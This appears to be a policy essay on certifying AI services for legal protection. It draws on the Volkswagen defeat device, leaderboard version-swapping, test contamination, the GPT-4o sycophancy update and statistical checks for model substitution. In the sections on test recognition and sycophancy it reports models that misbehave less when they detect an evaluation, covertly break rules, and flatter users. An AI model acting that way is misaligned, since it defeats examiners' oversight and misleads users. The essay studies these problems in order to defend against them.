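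Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. Two years later, they changed the software so that a car would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software use the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests. Volkswagen installed this version in cars it had already sold and told regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

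### The road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

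On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The same two cars emitted roughly half the limit or less on the standard cycle in a state laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens. The third car generally stayed within the limit but emitted about ten times as much as allowed in the hills, so a high reading on the road does not prove that anyone cheated. The engineers tested only three cars and limited their conclusions to those.

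Regulators took more than a year to establish the cause. California's air agency and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical problems. The EPA formally accused the company on September 18, 2015. A week later, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

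### What the cheating cost

The software was in about 590,000 American cars and, according to Volkswagen's *Key events*, around 11 million cars worldwide. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims by the government. It had already agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and the pollution. The four amounts total $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each American car.

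Volkswagen has put the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion, according to *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025). The German court sentenced two of the four managers to prison. These penalties are severe, but they came a decade or more after the engineers began the project. In 2006, the people involved had to weigh a sure loss of sales against a small chance that somebody would measure the cars' emissions on the road.

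### Whether Europe closed the gap

Europe also relied on laboratory tests, although the European Commission's own research center had reported in 2011 that cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes the changes made after 2015. New models must now pass a road test with portable instruments. National authorities must check cars already in use, the Commission can test cars itself and suspend approvals, and outside groups may run their own tests. The first road limit was more lenient than the laboratory limit, at 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometer instead of 80.

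The road test seems to have worked for new diesels. Yang, Rushton and Tate's *Detected or not* analyzed 359,502 roadside measurements of passenger cars from 2021 to 2023. The newest diesels, which had passed the road test, emitted so little NOx that the instruments often could not distinguish it from background noise. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) also credits the road test and finds that diesel emissions have come close to the low levels of gasoline cars.

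ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million older cars with suspicious emissions, from many manufacturers, are still on the road in Europe and Britain. Companies had recalled more than 10 million cars by 2019, but the limited data showed that this had only a small effect on NOx emissions. ICCT also reports that even diesels certified to strict standards sometimes emit two to four times the limit. The auditors warned that manufacturers might tune cars to the conditions of the road test, and suggested testing outside those conditions too.

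The gap between official and real-world emissions persisted for carbon dioxide, where the official figure still comes from a laboratory test. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* finds that plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official value in 2023, mainly because the test assumed that owners would drive on battery power much more than they did. Fuel monitors on 220,000 of these cars showed emissions only 14% below those of conventional cars, according to Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. A wrong assumption about how people use a product can produce such a gap even without a defeat device.

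### Submitting a different AI version

An AI developer can mislead an examiner more simply than Volkswagen did, by submitting one model and releasing another. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs a public leaderboard on which users ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. These votes produce each model's score, according to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025).

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which ranks models by votes. The score put it in second place, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. Meta's announcement called the version experimental. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized, and LMArena changed its rules. The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd in the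 same voting. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before the release. A developer could try many versions and publish only the best score. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will, by chance, be about 20 points too high on average. The study suggests that the problem arose gradually, as the organizers made concessions to certain large providers. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.

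The same swap would matter far more if the score gave a company a legal defense, because a leaderboard affects only its reputation. An examiner could record a digital fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its filters, and the law could protect only services that match that fingerprint. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, someone would have to be able to inspect those computers to check the match.

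### Training toward the questions

A developer can also submit the right model after training it on the test questions. Suppose an examiner has 1,000 questions about drug combinations and 600 of them have leaked. A chatbot that has memorized those 600 and gets 5% of the others wrong will make 20 errors, so its measured error rate will be 2%. Patients, who ask new questions, will get wrong answers 5% of the time.

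Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing about 1,200 new problems in the style of a well-known public test. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of memorizing. This is reassuring about the best developers of the time, but they had less incentive to inflate their scores than they would if a higher score brought legal immunity.

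It can be hard to tell whether anyone meant to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include test questions and answers. A model can also adapt to a test without seeing its exact questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that training on even limited Chatbot Arena data could produce relative gains of up to 112% on similar questions.

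Preparing for a test can be useful. If a developer studies common drug combinations because the examiner will ask about them, patients benefit. The certificate is misleading only if the service improves on just the questions the examiner asks.

### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to detect a test, but a language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, perhaps because tests often look artificial and its training text contains many descriptions of them.

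Researchers have measured this in two main ways. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models directly whether each of 1,000 prompts and conversations came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This shows that a model can tell the two apart when asked, but not how often it does so unprompted.

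The other method is to count how often a model brings up being tested without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2025, put the figure at about 13% of conversations in its automated tests. This count can miss cases, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Recognizing a test can also change a model's behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found causal evidence that models covertly broke rules less often when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described a short examination by Apollo, an independent evaluator. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehavior, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought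 it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. An examiner in that position should decline to certify the model's behavior, even if it scores well.

The size of the error depends on how often recognition happens. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *f* in ordinary use, recognizes a share *r* of test questions, and never fails on those. The measured failure rate is

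*f* × (1 − *r*)

If the true rate is 1% and the model recognizes 13% of the questions, the measured rate will be 0.87%, and ordinary sampling error would often be larger than that difference. If it recognizes 90%, the measured rate will be 0.1%, and a product ten times as dangerous as certified could qualify for protection.

Laws against cheating may not cover a model that learns by itself to recognize tests. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that an English judge ruled in July 2026 on claims over diesel cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën. She held that a defeat device must have an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the emission controls work differently when the device senses the test, and she rejected most of the main allegations. The claimants' lawyers said courts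 elsewhere in Europe had read the law more broadly. If an AI law withdrew protection only for intentional cheating, a developer whose model had learned to recognize tests by itself would still be protected. It would be better for protection to depend on whether the certified result holds in ordinary use, whatever the developer intended.

### Countermeasures and their limits

| Countermeasure | A different version | Training toward questions | Test recognition |
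| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret, changing questions | Does not help | Helps while the questions stay secret | Helps little |
| Tests through customer accounts | Helps if the developer cannot identify the accounts | Helps little | Helps if the questions look ordinary |
| Comparison with real use | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Access to the model's internals | Helps | May help | May help |
| Whistleblower rewards | Help | Help if it was deliberate | Help if staff knew and hid it |
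| Large penalties | Help | Help if the law can prove it | Help only if intent is not required |

Secret questions cost little, but an examiner who sends them to a developer's computers reveals them to the developer. Each question is safe to use only once, unless the examiner can run the model on separate machines. New questions also make it harder to compare this year's score with last year's, so the examiner has to check that both sets are equally difficult. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of questions they cannot see. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* examines the risks of leaving evaluation to private companies that hide parts of their method. An independent panel could review the questions in confidence, and the examiner could publish them after retiring them.

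An examiner who opens an ordinary customer account tests the whole service, including its filters. Such a test would have caught the Llama 4 substitution immediately if Meta had been selling the model as a service. A developer might still notice an account that sends 5,000 medical questions in a day, so the examiner would have to spread them over many accounts and several weeks. Some tests, such as asking for help with a weapon, also break the customer rules, and the company may rightly close the account. The law would have to protect licensed examiners from being punished by companies, without revealing to the companies who the examiners are.

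Comparing test results with real use is probably the most valuable check, because it can reveal a difference in behavior whatever the cause. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 dangerous answers to an examiner's 5,000 questions about drug combinations, and pharmacists then find 45 in a random sample of 5,000 answers to real customers. The rates are 0.4% and 0.9%, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. The examiner would still have to find out why the rates differ, since customers may be asking harder questions.

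The developer holds the records, however, and may hand over only some of them, much as Cruise's first written report omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The examiner should draw the sample directly from the company's systems. Medical conversations are also private, and removing names may not hide a patient's identity. Even with complete records, a pharmacist can't always tell whether an answer was dangerous without knowing the patient's history.

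An examiner with access to a model's internals can study the calculations that produce its answers. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing tests and found that the model misbehaved more often in some cases. An examiner could use this method to check whether a good score depends on the model recognizing the test. But researchers can't be sure that they have found every relevant pattern, and suppressing one may have other effects on the model. Developers will also worry about trade secrets, so the examiner would probably have to work on the company's premises.

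Whistleblower rewards can help expose organized cheating because it needs several people, any of whom might report it. Volkswagen's employees disagreed about the defeat device at a meeting before the first cars went on sale, and engineers explained it to more senior managers in 2012. When the penalties collected exceed $1 million, the American vehicle safety program can pay an informant 10% to 30% of them, and in 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. A reward that large could make up for a lost career. But rewards don't help when a model recognizes tests without its developer's knowledge, and they may attract weak claims that officials have to investigate.

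### Why a larger reward needs a larger penalty

A company that cares only about money has reason to cheat when the certificate is worth more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. More generous legal protection makes the certificate worth more, so it increases the penalty needed to deter cheating.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million in damages over the life of a certificate, cannot pass the certification test honestly, and has a 20% chance of being caught if it cheats. If certification halves damages, a false certificate saves the developer $10 million, so the penalty must exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable. If certification gives full immunity, a false certificate saves $20 million, and the penalty must exceed $100 million.

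Immunity can also make cheating less likely to be discovered, because injured people's lawyers may never see the company's internal records. If this cut the chance of discovery to 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million. Private verifiers that compete by being lenient would lower the chance further.

A fine that only takes back the profits is too small, because a company that is only sometimes caught still profits on average. One remedy is to fine the company and also cancel its protection back to the day it obtained it by fraud, so that everyone injured since then can sue and the total the company owes grows with the harm. The SAFETY Act rules out retroactive loss of protection because sellers want certainty, but a seller that lied to get its certificate has a poor claim to certainty. Courts would have to extend the filing deadlines for people injured several years earlier.

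Volkswagen could survive a bill of more than €30 billion, but a start-up with $5 million could not pay even the smallest penalty in the example, and insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate fraud. Legislators could require such a company to post a bond before it receives protection, or make managers who take part in the fraud personally liable. They could also offer less protection, so that a company would gain less from a false result.

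## Behavior that changes after certification: ChatGPT's April 2025 update

A certificate can become misleading even if nobody cheats, because developers keep changing the services they sell. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after four days.

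### How the update passed its tests

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what changed in training. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. The model then becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data.

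Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree.

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. The new version generally did well on automated tests of skills such as math, coding and chat. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it.

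Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of this impression, and it released the update because the trial users had liked it. But the trial had much the same weakness as the training, since both relied on what users liked in the moment.

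OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The updated model had flattered people, fueled their anger, and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful statements.

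OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testers, and block a release over bad behavior even if a user trial went well. It also promised to announce subtle changes. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be small. For the same reason, OpenAI probably would not have reported the update under a law that required developers to report only significant changes.

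### A certificate from the week before

If an examiner had certified ChatGPT on April 17 and the certificate covered only the tested version, it would have stopped applying to each user when that user received the update, and applied again after the rollback. That is the right result, although users could not easily have known which version they were using.

A certificate of OpenAI's process would have stayed valid throughout, since the company appears to have followed its procedures. Legal protection based on that certificate would have blocked claims over the sycophantic version.

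A certificate for answers about drug combinations is harder to assess. The update probably changed little of what the model knew about drugs. But if a user writes that she has taken ibuprofen with her blood thinner for years and feels great, a sycophantic model may agree that the combination is safe. An examiner who asked only neutral questions might have measured the same error rate before and after the update.

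### What can alter a service

Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The example of the medical search index comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's announcements.

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Weights, the numbers that training sets | OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026 and updated it on March 16 |
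| System instructions | On January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's instructions to make it more conversational |
| Settings | In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally cut the thinking time of users who had chosen extended thinking, and took 25 days to restore it |
| Routing | In March 2026, OpenAI began to switch paying users who reached a usage limit to a smaller model |
| Tools and data | In November 2026, OpenAI offered software developers a medical search index, whose contents can change while the model stays the same |
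| Memory | Stored information about a user sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse |
| Filters | A developer loosens a filter because it blocks too many harmless questions |
| Customer fine-tuning | A hospital trains the model further on its own documents |
| Users | By 2025, many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier |

OpenAI changes ChatGPT's models often. Between January 22 and March 16, 2026, it announced four changes to the Instant models, or about one every two and a half weeks.

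Developers do not intend every change in an AI service's behavior. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X, because of rogue employees or bad updates. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

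### What a certificate can attach to

A fixed version of the model is easiest to certify. Developers often keep old versions available to business customers. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, for example, it kept the model available to companies that build their own software on it. A hospital could keep using the model that the examiner had tested, but its patients would miss later improvements, such as an October 2025 update that made GPT-5 Instant better at recognizing distress. The certificate also wouldn't cover the instructions and tools that the hospital adds.

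Certifying the complete service, including its instructions, tools, filters and settings, comes closest to certifying what the patient uses, but it causes delays. If a full examination takes three weeks and the developer updates the service every two, each version is replaced before its examination ends. The developer would have to update the service less often or sell an uncertified version much of the time.

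Certifying the developer's process for making changes avoids this delay, and the FDA's change control plans do something similar for narrow medical software. The GPT-4o update shows the risk of this approach, because OpenAI had a detailed process that did not test for the fault that mattered. The most workable choice is probably to certify the complete service and let the developer make routine changes under a testing plan that the examiner has approved.

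### Checking that the service on sale is the certified one

An examiner inside the company can compare the model's files with the certified ones. An outsider sees only the chatbot's answers, and their wording varies each time, so one unfamiliar answer doesn't show that the model has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical question. A tester puts the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model. The reference can also be a set of answers that the tester saved earlier. If *A* is one set of answers, *B* is the other and *S* is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character, the difference between the sets is

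*S(A, A)* + *S(B, B)* − 2*S(A, B)*

Suppose two reference answers match at 30 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 30, and a reference answer and a service answer match at only 24. The difference is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To test whether 12 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and counts how often the difference is at least 12.

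The test typically caught 77% of altered models, such as compressed versions that cost less to run, using about 250 answers from each of the two models being compared. Gao and colleagues also trained a model further on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed detectably, so a customer's fine-tuning in one subject can affect a model's behavior in others. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024, at less than $1 per check, and found that 11 differed from the originals.

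Later methods use other signs. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) records which of several equivalent tools, such as rival calendar programs, a model chooses, and ignores the text. *KBF* (2026) compares models' factual knowledge, including the mistakes they make consistently. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts answers the claimed model would be very unlikely to give, which can expose a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

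| Test | What it had to detect | Detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | A different model | 100%, but about 75% for some pairs of Llama models | Set at 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | A different model | All 630 pairs | None in 36 comparisons |
| *KBF* | A cheaper model | All 155 cases | None in 16 comparisons |
| Mei and colleagues | Another model answering 10% of 200 requests | At least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on 26 honest services |
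| Mei and colleagues | The model's previous release answering up to 25% of requests, in the hardest setting | At most 7% of the time | At most 0.2% |

The last row is the most worrying for certification, because a developer's own updates tend to produce models closely related to the certified one. A complete switch should be easier to detect than a switch for one request in four. Older methods were worse at detecting substitutions that affected a small share of requests. After Mei and colleagues adjusted them to tolerate legitimate differences in settings, neither Model Equality Testing nor the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected a 10% substitution.

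Text-based tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider. Wang and colleagues left five models unchanged and gave each one three different system prompts, one of them a single blank space. Model Equality Testing wrongly indicated a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test did so in 8. The tool-choice test did so in only 1. If a certificate covers the complete service, however, a new system prompt is a real change, and a test that ignores it might miss an incident like those involving Grok.

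All these tests need a trusted reference. A tester checking a suspect reseller can use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that 11 of 24 resold services failed an identity check. If the developer itself is being tested, the examiner needs saved answers from the certified model or a working copy of it.

Passing a certification test does not prove that every customer gets the certified model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could recognize well-known test questions and use the right model only for those. The paper suggests secure hardware that can prove which model is running, but providers would have to install it. A legislature could reasonably require them to do so in return for legal protection.

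Cheaper methods can signal that a model may have changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the models gave to possible first words. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 services. Hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the services on a large marketplace provide these probabilities. A 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues works without them. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model can change which word it favors. Neither method shows what changed or whether it matters. Such a signal would not have identified sycophancy in April 2025, but it could have prompted an examiner to start testing.

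### When the standard changes

The definition of good behavior can also change while a service stays the same. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and announced five revisions to the spec between September 2025 and October 2026. The October 27, 2025 revision added guidance on users who show signs of delusions or mania, and discouraged language that could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot. An answer that met the September 2025 version could therefore fail to meet the October 2025 version.

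In its revision of October 29, 2026, OpenAI went further and reorganized the document around five values. Its models should follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, leave people in control of their own choices, and show care. OpenAI also changed some default behaviors and dropped most of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier edition that included default guidance on formatting. A certificate that measured compliance with those style rules would now be weak evidence of whether the model does what OpenAI wants.

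On the same day, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it less flattering, 18 months after the GPT-4o episode. The update reached signed-out users and those on the free and cheapest plans, but the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change. An examiner would have had to determine which edition of the standard applied and which customers had the new model.

A certificate should name a dated edition of its standard. If the developer wrote the standard, the law should also stop the developer from making it easier to meet while the certificate lasts. An independent standard written by the examiner would be safer, but it would also need revision as people learned about new kinds of harm.

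### A rule for a service that changes every two weeks

In this invented example, an examiner asks a complete drug-information service 5,000 questions and finds 20 dangerous answers, a rate of 0.4%. The service passes because the law allows up to 30. The developer updates the service every two weeks.

| Event | Required test | Legal protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine change to weights, instructions, filters or settings | Short test before release | Continues if the service passes |
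| New generation of model, new tool or new group of users | Full retest | Covers the new version only if it passes |
| Emergency fix | Short test within three days | Depends on the result |
| Unreported change, or a rise in complaints | Full retest | Depends on the result |
| Six months since the last full test | Full retest | Expires unless the service has passed again |

The short test has 1,000 new questions, and the service fails if it gives nine or more dangerous answers. A service that has not become worse would give about four, and would fail by chance about 2% of the time, or roughly once every two years. If an update tripled the rate of dangerous answers, the service would fail about 85% of the time. If the update only doubled the rate, it would fail about 41% of the time, so the short test mainly catches updates that make the service much worse.

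Small changes can add up. If every update made the rate 5% worse, no single step would be noticeable, but after 13 updates the rate would have risen from 0.4% to about 0.75%. The full retest at six months would catch this increase about 88% of the time. The examiner should always compare the service with the certified version, because comparing it with the previous update would miss such a gradual change.

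Running the full test before each of the 26 updates in a year would require pharmacists to grade 130,000 answers, which would take more than 4,300 hours at two minutes per answer. Under the rule above, they would grade 36,000 answers in 1,200 hours, plus any extra retests.

The short test should also include paired versions of the same question, each asked once neutrally and once by a user who clearly hopes for a particular answer. If the certified version changes its advice in 10 of 500 pairs, an update that changes it in 40 should not go out. OpenAI could have run a test like this in April 2025.

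No list of tests covers a fault that nobody has thought of. The developer could therefore release each update to a small group of volunteers first, let the examiner read a random sample of their conversations, and give hands-on testers the power to demand a full retest. Monitoring after release also helps. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in less than a week because its automated tools had flagged more content as a possible problem. Unlike the supplemental reports in the FRONTIER Act, the scheduled tests would take place whether or not anyone had noticed a problem.

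### An injury before the retest

Suppose the developer adds a new tool on June 1, before the full retest ends on June 22. On June 10, the woman in the invented case asks about a painkiller and gets the answer that injures her. If the law protected the developer until it failed a test, the developer would have no reason to test quickly, and she would bear the risk of an untested change. But denying protection for all three weeks would penalize a developer whose new version was as safe as the old one.

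Tying the protection to the version instead of the date would be better. If the June 1 version passes on June 22, it was just as safe on June 10, so the protection can apply from its release. If it fails, or if the developer replaces it before the examiner finishes, a person harmed on June 10 can sue as usual. A developer that wants certainty can wait for the result before releasing the update. The same rule works for emergency fixes, and a return to the certified version would need no new test.

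A version that passes the short test but later fails the full one is a harder case. The developer did what the law required and will object to losing protection retroactively, as security companies did under the SAFETY Act. But the short test misses a doubled error rate more than half the time, and someone has to bear the resulting losses. Losing protection would not make the developer automatically liable, because the woman would still have to prove that it was careless, and the developer could use the short test as evidence of care. It therefore seems fair to let the full retest determine whether the developer keeps its protection. In a case like GPT-4o's, a jury could then weigh the good scores against the testers' sense that something was off.

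She would also need to know which version had answered her. While OpenAI was releasing the April update, two people could have asked ChatGPT the same question on the same day and gotten answers from different versions. A developer that wants protection should have to record the version, instructions and tools behind every answer. If it cannot produce that record, the court should treat the answer as uncertified.
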